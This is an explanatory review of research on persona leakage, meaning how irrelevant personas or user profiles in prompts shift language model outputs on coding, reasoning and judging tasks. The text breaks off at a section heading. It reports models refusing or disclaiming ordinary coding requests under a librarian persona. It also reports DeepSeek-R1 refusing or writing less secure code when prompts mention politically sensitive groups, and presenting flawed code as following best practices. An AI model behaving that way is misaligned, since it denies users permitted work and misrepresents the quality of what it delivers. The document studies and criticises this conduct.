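# How persona instructions affect language model outputs on unrelated tasks

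## What persona leakage is and how it is measured

A persona is a character, role or set of traits that someone instructs or trains a language model to express, such as a pirate, a cardiologist, or an assistant who loves cats. Persona leakage is a change in the model's output caused by a persona or stored user preference that is irrelevant to the task.

Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) report a clear case of persona leakage in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*. They gave two models twelve programming tasks, five times each, under several personas. One persona was a biography of a research librarian that didn't mention coding. Under that biography, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 included a disclaimer in 55 of its 60 answers, saying roughly that it was a librarian and not a software developer, and 12 of the 60 contained no code. The average share of tests passed fell from 0.92 to 0.67.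 With the same biography, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote the code without disclaimers, and its average fell from 0.97 to 0.95. The researchers had intended the librarian biography as a control and counted the disclaimers only after noticing them, so the counts describe one experiment and don't confirm a prediction.

The biography was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. Developers can also build a persona into a model by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, either on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) or on rewards (reinforcement learning). A model given no persona still has a recognisable default persona, usually that of a polite assistant.

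Developers often have one model, the teacher, generate data to train another, the student. If the teacher has been given a persona, traces of it can end up in the student's training data. Developers also use language models as judges, to score or compare outputs, and a persona given to the judge can affect those judgments.

### Leakage as a difference

Measuring leakage takes a set of tasks, a feature of the output that one can put a number on, and a neutral baseline: the same model and the same tasks, with the persona removed or replaced by a plain instruction. Write $f(y)$ for the feature. It could be 1 if the output mentions cats and 0 if not, or the share of tests that a program passes, or a judge's grade. If $y_i^{P}$ is the output on task $i$ with the persona and $y_i^{0}$ the output with the baseline, the leak over $n$ tasks is

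$$L_f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(y_i^{P}) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(y_i^{0}).$$

Take an invented example. A model with a cat-lover persona writes 1,000 code samples, and 30 of them mention cats. The same model without the persona writes 1,000 samples for the same tasks, and 2 mention cats. The leak is 3.0% minus 0.2%, or 2.8 percentage points. ("Fifteen times as many cats" describes the same data and sounds a good deal worse.)

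The subtraction matters because some apparent effects of a persona would have appeared without it. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) looked for spillover, a change in one trait caused by assigning another. They gave five open models personas based on occupation, mood, personality or politics, and measured how uniform the outputs were on the unassigned traits. Llama 3.3 70B with an assigned occupation was very uniform on happiness, scoring 0.05 on a scale where 0 means the same label every time. Some of the uniformity followed stereotypes about the assigned persona and some was the models' default, but measuring uniformity alone can't separate the two.

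An average change can also hide leakage, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If a persona led a judge to add a point to half the essays and take a point off the other half, the mean grade would stay the same even though every grade had changed. Averaging the absolute changes would catch this, but random sampling alone also produces absolute changes, so they would need to be compared with the differences between two runs of the baseline.

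### Semantic leakage and expression leakage

Earlier work that wasn't about personas also compared matched prompts. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave 13 models 109 short prompts, each containing a detail that should not have affected the answer. GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". In another completion, a man who likes koalas favoured eucalyptus leaves. They called this effect semantic leakage.

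Each test prompt had a control prompt without the detail ("His favorite food is"). An embedding method, which turns text into numbers that reflect its meaning, measured how close each output was to the leaking concept. A pair scored 1 if the test output was closer to "koalas" than the control output was, 0 if it was further away, and 0.5 for a tie. The Leak-Rate is the average over all pairs, and a model that doesn't leak should get 50%. All 13 models scored above 50% on all three similarity measures, with rates from 61.2% to 85.5%. Llama models tuned to follow instructions leaked more than the base Llama models.

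A Leak-Rate of 75% would result if the concept pulled half the outputs towards itself and the other half fell on either side at random, so it doesn't mean that three quarters of the outputs leaked. The rate also counts only the direction of a shift, not its size. The researchers wrote the prompts by hand and picked concepts with strong associations, so the rates don't estimate how often leakage happens in ordinary use. A human check supports the basic finding, though it gave a somewhat lower rate for Llama 3 70B Instruct. Two annotators who didn't know the purpose of the study put that model at 66.7%, while the automatic measures gave 71.2% to 77.3%.

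In *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025) applied the method to mood instead of facts and called the effect expression leakage. They put a happy, neutral or unhappy sentence before an unrelated one, as in "I lost my keys on the way here. Her passion is". A sentiment classifier then estimated how strongly the completion expressed the mood of the first sentence, and a pair counted as a leak if the estimate was higher than for the control. Twelve small Llama and Qwen models scored between 0.65 and 0.77 on the 60 handwritten items, where 0.5 again means no leakage. Unhappy sentences leaked more than happy ones.

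The paper's results don't support the claim in its introduction that targeted prompting helps. With an added instruction to ignore irrelevant information, the rate for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 0.65 to 0.60 on the handwritten items but rose from 0.66 to 0.70 on an automatically generated set.

The effect of model size is also unsettled. Köprü and colleagues found less expression leakage in larger models of the same family, although leakage in the Llama base models stayed about the same across sizes on the handwritten items. For semantic leakage, Veronika Smilga's *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) found that smaller models generally leaked less, though leakage did not rise steadily with size.

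A concept in a prompt can leak into a model's output even when it describes someone other than the person the model is asked about. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested this with prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models leaked, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same man. The concept's presence in the prompt is enough to cause leakage, so the school bus driver need not be a bad guess about a person, made by reading too much into the one thing the model knows about him. If this carries over to personas, which the experiment didn't test, a trait in a system prompt could affect the output even where the model isn't playing the character.

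### Three forms of leakage

Visible mentions, such as the librarian's disclaimer or a cat in a code comment, are the easiest form of leakage to find, and a keyword search will count most of them. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) reports markers of the user's demographic background in answers to unrelated programming problems. Greetings were the most frequent marker, at 65%.

A persona can also change the quality of a model's work or the decision it reaches, whether or not the persona is visible in the output. The classic study, *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023), assigned 19 personas (by race, gender, religion, disability and politics) to four models and tested them on 24 datasets of reasoning and knowledge questions, with three wordings of the persona instruction and three runs of each. The baseline was the persona "a human", which scored no differently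 from having no persona. On ChatGPT-3.5, 80% of the personas did significantly worse than the baseline on at least one dataset. This is a weak test, since with 24 datasets and a 5% significance level, one or two drops could easily occur by chance. The size of the drops is stronger evidence, as the physically disabled and religious personas lost on average more than 35% in accuracy relative to the baseline.

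Part of that loss came from open refusals. The model would apologise that, as a physically disabled person, it couldn't do mathematics, and such refusals made up 58% of that persona's errors. But large gaps remained when Gupta and colleagues compared pairs of personas only on questions the model had answered under both. The Trump supporter persona scored 39% lower than the Obama supporter persona on college mathematics, and nothing in the answers indicated why. Telling the model not to rely on stereotypes did little to help. GPT-4-Turbo showed the effect for fewer personas (42%).

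The third form is a statistical trace that no reader would notice in any single output. The nearest measured example comes from Chen and colleagues, though it involves a word in the prompt rather than a persona. They gave base models the sentence "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and measured the probabilities of the next word. Across stereotypically female and male concepts, the log-odds moved towards the stereotyped pronoun by an average of 0.66 compared with a sentence about walking down the street. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, that nearly doubles the odds. The shift is detectable only across many samples or in the probabilities themselves, but a student model does train on many samples.

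### Relevance depends on the task

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) define a persona's relevance by the task it is used for. Being uneducated or an expert in mathematics is relevant to solving an equation, but being called Gustavo is not. They tested nine open models on 27 tasks with known answers, using personas with twelve names and six favourite colours that should not have affected the results. Depending on the model, these details had a significant effect on 14% to 59% of the tasks, and the largest drop in performance was almost 30 percentage points.

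That figure should be interpreted cautiously because it uses the worst persona in the group. The lowest of twelve noisy scores will usually fall below the baseline even if names have no effect. But a regression over all models and tasks also found a significant average loss for names and colours, so picking the minimum doesn't fully explain the effect. Larger models were no more robust by default. Stating in the prompt that irrelevant attributes shouldn't matter helped only the models with 70 billion parameters or more.

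Leakage is harder to identify when the role fits the task. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, ran real requests in which a user had assigned a role, such as a cardiologist writing a guideline on heart failure, with and without the role on eight recent models. Answers in role mostly showed more expert depth, which is what the user asked for, so it would be odd to call that leakage. But they were also worse at following explicit rules about format and content, such as writing exactly eight sentences or ending on a given phrase. Strict compliance fell by 17 to 30 percentage points in every model, and differences in length didn't explain the drop. Being a cardiologist doesn't make someone worse at following such rules, so the drop looks much more like leakage, even though the role was relevant to the task.

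The librarian is a borderline case. Salomon and colleagues call its refusals appropriate to the role, and they are if the user wanted a simulated librarian, but they are leakage if the user wanted working code. One could similarly argue that some of the accuracy lost in Gupta and colleagues' tests is obedience, because one of their instructions told the model to mirror the "knowledge and abilities" of the persona. The researchers answer that none of the 19 personas gives any good reason for a lower score, so the model obeyed a stereotype. That seems right, but their numbers still come from prompts that instructed the model to let the persona affect its answers, and a persona that only sets a tone might leak less.

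### Telling a persona from a change of wording

Adding a persona also changes the wording of the prompt, and models react to wording alone. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had five models judge the same material using five wordings of each instruction that human raters considered largely equivalent. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, repeated runs with the same wording scored 0.89. Agreement across different wordings averaged 0.40 in the paper's table of results, though the running text gives 0.24. In some settings, changing the wording flipped the ranking of the models being judged. An experimenter who compares one persona prompt with one neutral prompt will therefore probably find a difference even if the persona itself has no effect.

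The remedy is to use many neutral prompts and measure how much their results vary. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) tested seven models with 162 personas, 30 control prompts ("helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it), and no persona. The control results mostly clustered around the no-persona result. The persona results were more spread out for every model and dataset, so wording alone doesn't explain the personas' effects.

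An often quoted result from the study is the gap of 38.56 percentage points between GPT-3.5's best and worst personas on a test of common misconceptions. This gap compares two personas with each other rather than with the baseline, so it isn't a leak as defined by the formula above. It is also the widest gap for any model and dataset. Averaged over three datasets, the gap between the best and worst personas was 20.77 points for GPT-3.5 and 4.58 for GPT-4.

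Studies also need to account for the persona's wording, because it can change the results. In that study, Gemma 7B refused 28.73% of prompts when assigned the persona "black person" and 3.00% when assigned "african-american person". One of Gupta and colleagues' three instructions raised the average loss for the physically disabled persona from 40% to 53%.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with twelve prompt templates and found that much of their apparent sensitivity to phrasing came from rigid scoring, which marks a correct answer wrong when it is worded unexpectedly. The variation shrank considerably when a language model judged the answers, but this moves part of the problem to the judge, whose verdicts also depend on wording. Using the same judge prompt for the persona and the baseline helps, because a judge that scores every answer too low lowers both scores equally, and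 the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Some error remains if the judge reacts to the persona's style. When Ji and colleagues had judges from other model families re-score 200 of their pairs, the effect of a role on factual correctness changed sign from one family to another. Their result on explicit rules didn't have this problem, because a program checked those.

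## How a persona in the prompt changes code

Code is useful for studying persona leakage because researchers can check whether it is correct by running tests. The results don't depend on the tone of the surrounding text or on a judge's opinion. To measure how readable or secure the code is, researchers need automatic code checkers or another language model, and those scores are less conclusive.

A prompt can describe the person the model is helping or give the model itself an identity. Researchers ran a sizeable experiment on each approach in 2026.

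### Describing the user

*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* tested two models on 1,055 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection with hidden tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, attempted each problem under 19 prompts. One prompt was neutral. The other 18 contained the line "You are assisting a developer with this background" and gave the developer's nationality (Brazilian, Indian or Spanish), gender (woman, man or non-binary) and experience (one year or seven). A little over 36,000 programs remained because GPT-OSS failed to deliver some of its answers, which matters for interpreting the results.

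The researchers had first tried five ways of including the background, such as a plain context line and a block of profile data, and kept the one that produced the most demographic references. That is a reasonable way to make an effect visible, but a coding assistant that merely stores a user profile might well show a smaller effect.

They then had Gemini count five kinds of marker in the reasoning the models write before answering and in the answers. They adjusted Gemini's instructions over four rounds, until it agreed with human labels more than 99% of the time.

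| Marker | Gemini, reasoning | Gemini, answer | GPT-OSS, reasoning | GPT-OSS, answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greeting from the user's culture | 19.2% | 65.4% | 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less |
| Four or more words in the user's language | 9.9% | 32.5% | 1.4% | 25.3% |
| Nationality | 30.2% | 8.6% | 70.1% | 16.7% |
| Experience | 41.1% | 24.9% | 31.0% | 0.1% |
| Gender | 12.3% | 9.5% | 31.1% | 0.9% |

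The user's gender and experience each came up in nearly a third of GPT-OSS's reasoning, although its answers alone suggest that it disregarded both. The share of Gemini's output with no marker rose from 12.6% on easy problems to 25.5% on hard ones, so a study that uses only hard problems will find less leakage of this kind.

Gemini solved 67.58% of the coding problems with the neutral prompt and fewer with each of the 18 personas. The drops ranged from 0.19 to 3.60 percentage points. The researchers reported an average drop of 1.54 points, though the rows of their table average closer to 1.7. The evidence that personas make code worse is weaker than it looks, because the researchers compared all 18 personas with the same single run of the neutral prompt. If that run happened to go well, every persona would look worse by comparison.

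The published counts allow a rough estimate of this risk. A persona prompt and the neutral prompt typically disagreed on about 110 of the 1,055 problems, in the sense that one solved the problem and the other didn't. If all of that disagreement were chance, the standard deviation of a single run would be

$$\frac{\sqrt{110/2}}{1055} \approx 0.7 \text{ percentage points},$$

and the average drop would be a little over two standard errors. That is suggestive, but a second neutral run could have shrunk it a good deal. Differences of this size do come and go. Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, compared a long professional profile with a one-line neutral prompt three times on the same 280 science questions, using the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, and got differences of 1.8, 0.0 and 0.4 points.

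Only the largest of the 18 drops stayed significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It was for the Indian non-binary junior developer, where 78 problems were solved only with the neutral prompt and 40 only with the persona. The difference between junior and senior personas is more persuasive evidence, and it doesn't depend on the neutral run. Scores fell by an average of 2.2 points with the nine junior personas and 1.1 points with the nine senior ones, a gap of about three standard errors by the same rough estimate. This pattern was picked out after the results were known, so it needs a new test. If it is real, it is unwelcome, because junior developers also want working code.

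GPT-OSS, by contrast, solved more problems with every persona than with the neutral prompt. It solved 36.68% with the neutral prompt and between 3.41 and 5.69 percentage points more with each persona, and all 18 gains were significant. The researchers report this correctly in the abstract, but in the introduction they describe lower correctness as a pattern in both models, which their tables contradict.

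The gains are probably mostly an artefact too. GPT-OSS often reached its limit on tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) while it was still reasoning and before it had written a program, which counts as a failure. This happened to 275 answers with the neutral prompt and to between 177 and 228 with each persona. Among completed answers, accuracy was 49.6% with the neutral prompt and about 51.0% with the personas, which reduces the gain from 4.5 points to roughly 1.4. This comparison is still uneven, because three quarters of the missing answers were to hard problems, so the personas' completed answers cover a slightly harder set.

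Kassis ran into a similar problem. On one benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 54.0% of the questions correctly on the first attempt with the short neutral prompt and 71.6% with the professional profile. Most of the gap came from dropped calls to the provider, and after retries the scores were 71.4% and 72.2%. The profile of an unrelated profession prevented the failures about as well as the matching one, so the cause was the length or format of the prompt. GPT-OSS failed by running out of tokens instead, and it isn't clear why this happened more with the neutral prompt. In both cases, a difference in how many answers arrived could easily be mistaken for a difference in ability.

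The clearest effect on Gemini's programs was a drop in maintainability, which by the usual thresholds was medium or large for all nine junior personas and small or negligible for the senior ones. The effect is measured with Cliff's delta, the probability that a random program written with the persona scores higher than a random neutral one, minus the probability that it scores lower. The table gives values from −0.135 to −0.52 for Gemini's maintainability scores, but in the abstract the researchers describe the effects on maintainability and style as negligible, with delta below 0.15 throughout. For the Spanish woman with one year of experience, the average score fell from 75.59 to 65.84, and the delta of −0.52 means that the neutral program would score higher in about 76% of random pairings. Having only one neutral run matters much less here, because the average of a thousand programs has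 an uncertainty of only about 0.3 points.

The lower maintainability scores may not mean the code was worse. The index combines the number of lines, the amount of branching and the number of symbols used, so longer programs tend to score lower. The researchers suspect that Gemini wrote more verbose, tutorial-like code for beginners, which some beginners would find helpful. They also say that text in the user's language could have inflated the line counts. GPT-OSS showed no such effect, with no delta above 0.075.

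The personas had almost no effect on code style or security. Seven of the 18 made Gemini's code slightly tidier, with deltas of at most 0.13, but none did this for GPT-OSS. A security scanner flagged 40 issues in about 20,000 Gemini programs and 916 in 16,117 GPT-OSS programs, with no pattern by persona. However, competitive programming problems rarely involve passwords, databases or web pages, so a model has few opportunities to write insecure code.

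### Political context and insecure code

For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on 50 coding tasks from ten areas of security, such as database access and cryptography. It ran the downloaded model directly, without the filters in DeepSeek's app. The system prompt described the model as a coding assistant and said whom the code was for, as in "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". This detail is context rather than a persona, but it is just as irrelevant to how the code should work. CrowdStrike tried 121 such prompts on every task, five times each.

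With no added context, 19% of the programs were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

Each combination produced only 250 programs, so a rate near 19% has a standard error of up to 2.5 points, and the highest of 121 such rates could exceed its true value by six points by chance. The Tibet figure alone is therefore weak evidence, but the increases also followed a pattern, which is stronger evidence. CrowdStrike reports significantly less secure code when prompts mention Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, all subjects that the Chinese government treats as sensitive. A smaller Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers showed largely the same biases, often more strongly.

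A language model scored the programs for security. One human annotator checked 85 of its verdicts and found it 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code, but that check doesn't establish whether it was equally accurate with and without the sensitive context. The refusals are easier to verify. DeepSeek-R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan in its reasoning, while Western models almost always wrote the code. CrowdStrike only guesses at the cause, suggesting that political training had an unintended side effect.

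### Giving the model a biography

In one experiment, Salomon and colleagues used four system prompts. The first had no persona. The second introduced Maya, a senior engineer who likes structure, and the third introduced Ron, a minimalist who has worked at startups. The fourth introduced Linnea, a librarian, to test whether any long biography would have the same effect as an engineer's. The 12 tasks asked for a new program, a bug fix or a reorganisation of working code, in Python or TypeScript. The experiment produced 480 answers.

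| Persona | Opus 4.8, tests passed | Opus 4.8, length | GPT-5.5, tests passed | GPT-5.5, length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.92 | | 0.97 | |
| Maya (structure) | 0.87 | +16% | 0.96 | −3% |
| Ron (minimalist) | 0.90 | −30% | 0.96 | −25% |
| Linnea (librarian) | 0.67 | −20% | 0.95 | −9% |

The researchers signed a list of hypotheses and decision rules before they collected the data. Several predictions held for Opus. Ron's answers were shorter and more alike from run to run than answers without a persona, and Maya's were longer. The researchers had also planned to test whether the librarian prompt was equivalent to no persona, and on Opus it was not. The librarian's effect on correctness was therefore part of a planned comparison, but the counts that explain it were not. The planned test of whether Maya and Ron left correctness unchanged was inconclusive on both models.

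The main planned claim, that the effect of a persona depends on the model, passed the planned test, but that test assumes that a persona has the same effect on every task. When the researchers allowed for variation between the 12 tasks, the difference between the models in correctness was no longer significant (p = 0.116). The difference in length in tokens was barely significant, and it stopped being significant when they left out one task whose prompt had accidentally given away hints about the hidden tests. The difference in length in characters was clearly significant, but they had made this the main measure after seeing the data. As the librarian, Opus added a disclaimer to nearly every answer and GPT-5.5 added none. This was the most striking contrast, and it is so large that these problems cast little doubt on it.

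All 12 answers without code came from three tasks that asked for a new program. Opus never refused to fix or reorganise existing code. The 12 answers without code scored zero, and the other 48 averaged about 0.84. If the 12 had scored as well as Opus usually does without a persona, the overall average would have been about 0.86, so missing code accounts for roughly three quarters of the fall in the average. The rest of the fall is about as large as the loss under Maya.

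No persona improved correctness on either model, but both models passed nearly all the tests without one. This ceiling effect left almost no room for improvement, so the result isn't evidence that personas can't improve correctness. A fair test of whether "you are a senior engineer" helps would need tasks that the model often fails without it.

Ron's short answers may also be explained by a sentence in his biography: "The code you write is usually shorter than your teammates." Opus may have inferred how a minimalist would write, or it may have followed this hint about length, and the experiment can't separate the two. GPT-5.5 also wrote shorter code when given Ron's biography, but showed no sign of playing a character, which fits the second explanation. Linnea's biography had no comparable sentence, so her results are better evidence for an effect of identity alone.

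Missing answers also complicate these results. GPT-5.5 returned six empty answers after hitting its length limit, all on the same task, four of them under Maya and none without a persona. The researchers excluded them. Counting them as failures would lower GPT-5.5's score under Maya from 0.96 to about 0.89, and the change would no longer be trivial.

A mismatched persona doesn't always hurt performance. Kassis found that, across nine sets of science questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored within 0.3 points of the matching profile when given the profile of an unrelated profession. Neither profile beat the plain neutral prompt. However, a geologist answering a chemistry question is a milder mismatch than a librarian writing TypeScript, and most of the questions were multiple choice, which leaves little room to play a role.

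The same profiles did lower results on 60 bioinformatics problems that the model had to solve using a command line and files. It solved 46.7% of them as an "experienced bioinformatician" and 56.7% with the neutral prompt. The profile runs to thousands of words, and the software sent it again at every turn, so the persona runs hit their token and time limits more often. In the first round, attempts that finished within the limits succeeded about 88% of the time under both prompts, which suggests that a persona can lower a score just by being long.

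### Leakage or obedience

Research on role-play would count Opus's refusals as a success and GPT-5.5's good TypeScript, written as a librarian, as a failure. The usual term for this failure is *character hallucination*, which means showing knowledge that the character shouldn't have. In the standard example, from *Character-LLM* (2023), an ancient Roman is asked how to write Python and ought to be confused. *CHARM* (2026) is a benchmark built on the same idea, in which the right response can be to abstain even though the model knows the answer. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) reports that most models can identify what a character doesn't know when asked directly, but ignore that limit when they speak as the character.

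The companies that make these models instead consider what the developer who wrote the system prompt would want. In its guidance for Claude, Anthropic says that a customer service assistant for a software product can typically help with a general coding question, because the developer would probably be happy with that. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), however, a recipe app's assistant is right to turn down a request for sports news.

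The recipe assistant has a job, and sports news falls outside it. Linnea's biography, by contrast, gave the model a history and a temperament but no job, and every task ended with an instruction to provide the code as a complete code block. A developer who wrote both prompts would almost certainly not want a refusal. Under Anthropic's guidance, Opus should therefore have written the program, and its refusal is better described as leakage.

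Obedience doesn't explain the rest of Opus's behaviour very well either. In at least 43 answers, Opus wrote that it was a librarian, or not a developer, but still supplied code, much of it correct. A model faithfully simulating someone who can't program would not have passed every test on four of the 12 tasks in all five runs. Opus produced ordinary work with remarks in character, and occasionally refused.

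For someone who only needs working programs, a refusal is less dangerous than flawed code, because a missing code block is easy to detect. One program that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for a financial institution in Tibet had passwords or keys written into the code and wasn't valid PHP, but the model presented it as following "PayPal's best practices". Anthropic asks Claude to be open about not helping and not to pass off a weaker answer as its best.

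When the prompt only describes the user, less reliable code can't be defended as obedience. Nobody asked Gemini to act as a junior developer from Spain, so if such a developer gets less reliable code, Gemini isn't following an instruction. For biographies, it would help to give Opus Linnea's life story again with an added sentence saying that it should affect only the tone of the answer, which Salomon and colleagues didn't try. If the refusals stopped, Opus had misread what the developer wanted, and a clearer prompt would fix the problem.

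## How personas and preferences change scores and rankings

A changed grade is harder to notice than a refusal to write code, because a language model judging with a persona still returns grades in the usual format. Someone who sees a 3 out of 5 can't tell from the grade that another prompt would have produced a 4. Whether the change matters depends on what the grade is for. Someone who uses a model to compare ten search engines mostly wants to know which is best, and a judge that is too harsh on all ten can still identify the best one.

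### When a stricter judge changes the ranking

Suppose a judge marks answers as right or wrong. Let $a$ be the share of a system's answers that really are right, $m$ the share of right answers that the judge rejects, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The system's measured score is

$$a(1-m) + (1-a)f = f + a(1-m-f).$$

A strict persona raises $m$ and a lenient one raises $f$. The measured gap between two systems is the true gap multiplied by $1-m-f$. If $m$ and $f$ are the same for every system, a change in strictness moves the scores closer together but doesn't change their order, unless the judge is worse than chance. The order can change if the persona affects some systems more than others, for example if a strict judge penalises short answers and only one system writes them. It can also change by luck, since random errors matter more when the gaps are small.

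An invented example with five systems shows both cases.

| System | Baseline judge | Stricter, evenly | Stricter, unevenly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Researchers often compare two rankings with a rank correlation called Kendall's $\tau$. It is the number of pairs of systems that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Five systems make ten pairs. The evenly stricter judge keeps all ten in order, so $\tau = 1$. The unevenly stricter judge swaps C and D, so $\tau = (9-1)/10 = 0.8$. If A fell to last place instead, four pairs would be reversed and $\tau$ would be $(6-4)/10 = 0.2$.

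Swapping A and B would also give 0.8, even though it changes the winner, so some studies add rank-biased overlap (RBO). RBO compares the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, with less weight at each step. At the usual setting, swapping the first two places in a long list lowers the score by 0.10, while swapping the third and fourth lowers it by less than 0.03.

C and D changed places because of a difference of 0.02. Near-ties like this are common in real comparisons. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, rewording the prompts typically moved a model's overall score by 0.034, while the best and worst of the 15 models were 0.242 apart. Some models still moved by up to seven places, because many models in the middle of the ranking had similar scores. The order is more stable when candidates are further apart. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two judges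 scored solutions to research-level mathematics under three different judging prompts. The prompts changed the scale of the scores, but the rank correlations between the sets of scores all stayed above 0.9.

### Search systems under five kinds of assessor

Mohtadi, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, studied how personas affect both relevance labels and the system rankings based on them. They used two collections from TREC, a long-running programme in which research groups submit search systems for comparison. DL20 has 54 mostly short, factual queries, and RAG24 has 86 longer, more open ones. Six models graded each document's relevance to its query from a summary of about 80 tokens. The baseline was UMBRELA, a standard prompt for grading relevance. In the other runs, the researchers put "You are acting as"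 and a persona before the same prompt.

The personas covered five roles. The first was an assessor whose background matched the query, the second was an expert in the query's general field, and the third, called "orthogonal", had a background chosen to be as remote from the query as possible. The last two were an evidence checker who penalises unsupported claims and a generic professional search rater. The researchers drew the first three roles from each of two collections of persona descriptions, which made eight persona prompts in all.

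The orthogonal role, a persona unrelated to the query, comes closest to testing for leakage. For a query about whether teachers should notify parents about state testing, one orthogonal persona was a designer of nightclub interiors. The evidence checker's prompt sets a different standard for relevance, so a change in its labels results at least partly from the model following its instructions.

Most models' labels stayed close to the baseline. Agreement was highest for the two open models with 70 billion parameters or more, and GPT-4o-mini was similarly stable. Agreement was clearly lower for the two small models, and GPT-4o's labels also drifted, especially on RAG24. When labels changed, they usually became one grade stricter or more lenient, and outright reversals were rare.

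The researchers also used weighted kappa to check whether personas moved the labels towards or away from those of human assessors. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and penalises disagreements more when the grades are further apart. No persona changed kappa by more than 0.013 for GPT-4o-mini. For LLaMA-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, the changes ranged from −0.051 to +0.039. Every persona lowered agreement for GPT-4o (by 0.043 to 0.116) and for LLaMA-3.1-8B (by 0.047 to 0.163).

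The researchers ranked the search systems by how well each one put relevant documents at the top of its first ten results. The table gives the rank correlation with the ranking based on human labels, and the average number of places a system moved when the judge had a persona.

| Judge | DL20: τ, baseline | DL20: τ, personas | DL20: places moved | RAG24: τ, baseline | RAG24: τ, personas | RAG24: places moved |
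| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | .902 | .627–.849 | 5.19 | .853 | .741–.824 | 4.17 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | .896 | .812–.932 | 2.15 | .925 | .834–.968 | 2.01 |
| GPT-4o | .937 | .866–.952 | 1.56 | .903 | .857–.944 | 1.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .928 | .932–.951 | 1.10 | .913 | .896–.922 | 0.99 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | .936 | .921–.942 | 0.86 | .902 | .892–.953 | 0.75 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | .932 | .911–.946 | 0.80 | .900 | .922–.958 | 2.21 |

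With LLaMA-3.1-8B as the judge, the baseline reversed the human order for about 5% of system pairs on DL20, and the worst persona reversed it for about 19%. One system moved 32 places in a ranking of 59. The other small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, was much more stable and produced the highest correlation in the table, so the evidence that small models are unstable comes largely from LLaMA.

GPT-4o's results show why label agreement is a poor guide to rankings. On RAG24, personas reduced its agreement with human labels more than they reduced LLaMA-3.1-8B's. But GPT-4o's average rank correlation fell only from .903 to .899, while LLaMA-3.1-8B's fell from .853 to .79. GPT-4o had mostly become stricter with all systems, as in the even column of the five-system example.

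Moving away from the baseline can also improve a ranking. Personas moved systems in LLaMA-3.1-70B's RAG24 ranking by 2.21 places, the second-highest figure on that dataset, but all eight brought the ranking closer to the human one. Its RBO rose from .639 to above .98 for seven of the eight, so much of the correction was near the top of the list. Qwen-2.5-72B's RBO also rose sharply for two personas, so $\tau$ can be high even when the top-ranked systems change.

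How far a persona moved the systems in the rankings was only loosely related to how unsuitable it was. The orthogonal personas from one collection caused the largest average movement on both datasets (2.31 and 2.66 places). Those from the other collection moved systems less than the generic search rater did on DL20 (1.67 places against 2.11), but more than it did on RAG24. The generic rater is close to a paraphrase of the ordinary task, so wording alone probably accounts for some of the movement under the stranger personas too.

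The systems that moved most on DL20 were neural ranking and reranking systems, which moved 3.7 to 4.2 places on average. On RAG24, they were pipelines that combine retrieval with text generation, which moved 4.3 to 8.8 places. These results are weaker evidence of a link between system type and movement than they appear, because the researchers described the types after picking out the systems that moved most and didn't check how common those types were among all the entries. Many entries in a competition about retrieval-augmented generation are likely to be pipelines of that kind.

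The personas also did not consistently favour any system. On DL20, only 7 of the 472 combinations of system and persona moved in the same direction under all six judges, compared with around 15 expected by chance if each judge's direction were random. A team that wanted to win by choosing the judge's persona would have to tailor it to a particular judge model.

The shift in strictness fits an earlier study of models that rank search results. *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (2025) found that the wording of a role strongly affected ranking quality in models with 8 billion parameters. Inside the models, the role interacted with the instruction but hardly at all with the representations of the query and document. A role may therefore change how a model applies the grading instruction more than how it reads the document.

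### Strict and lenient graders

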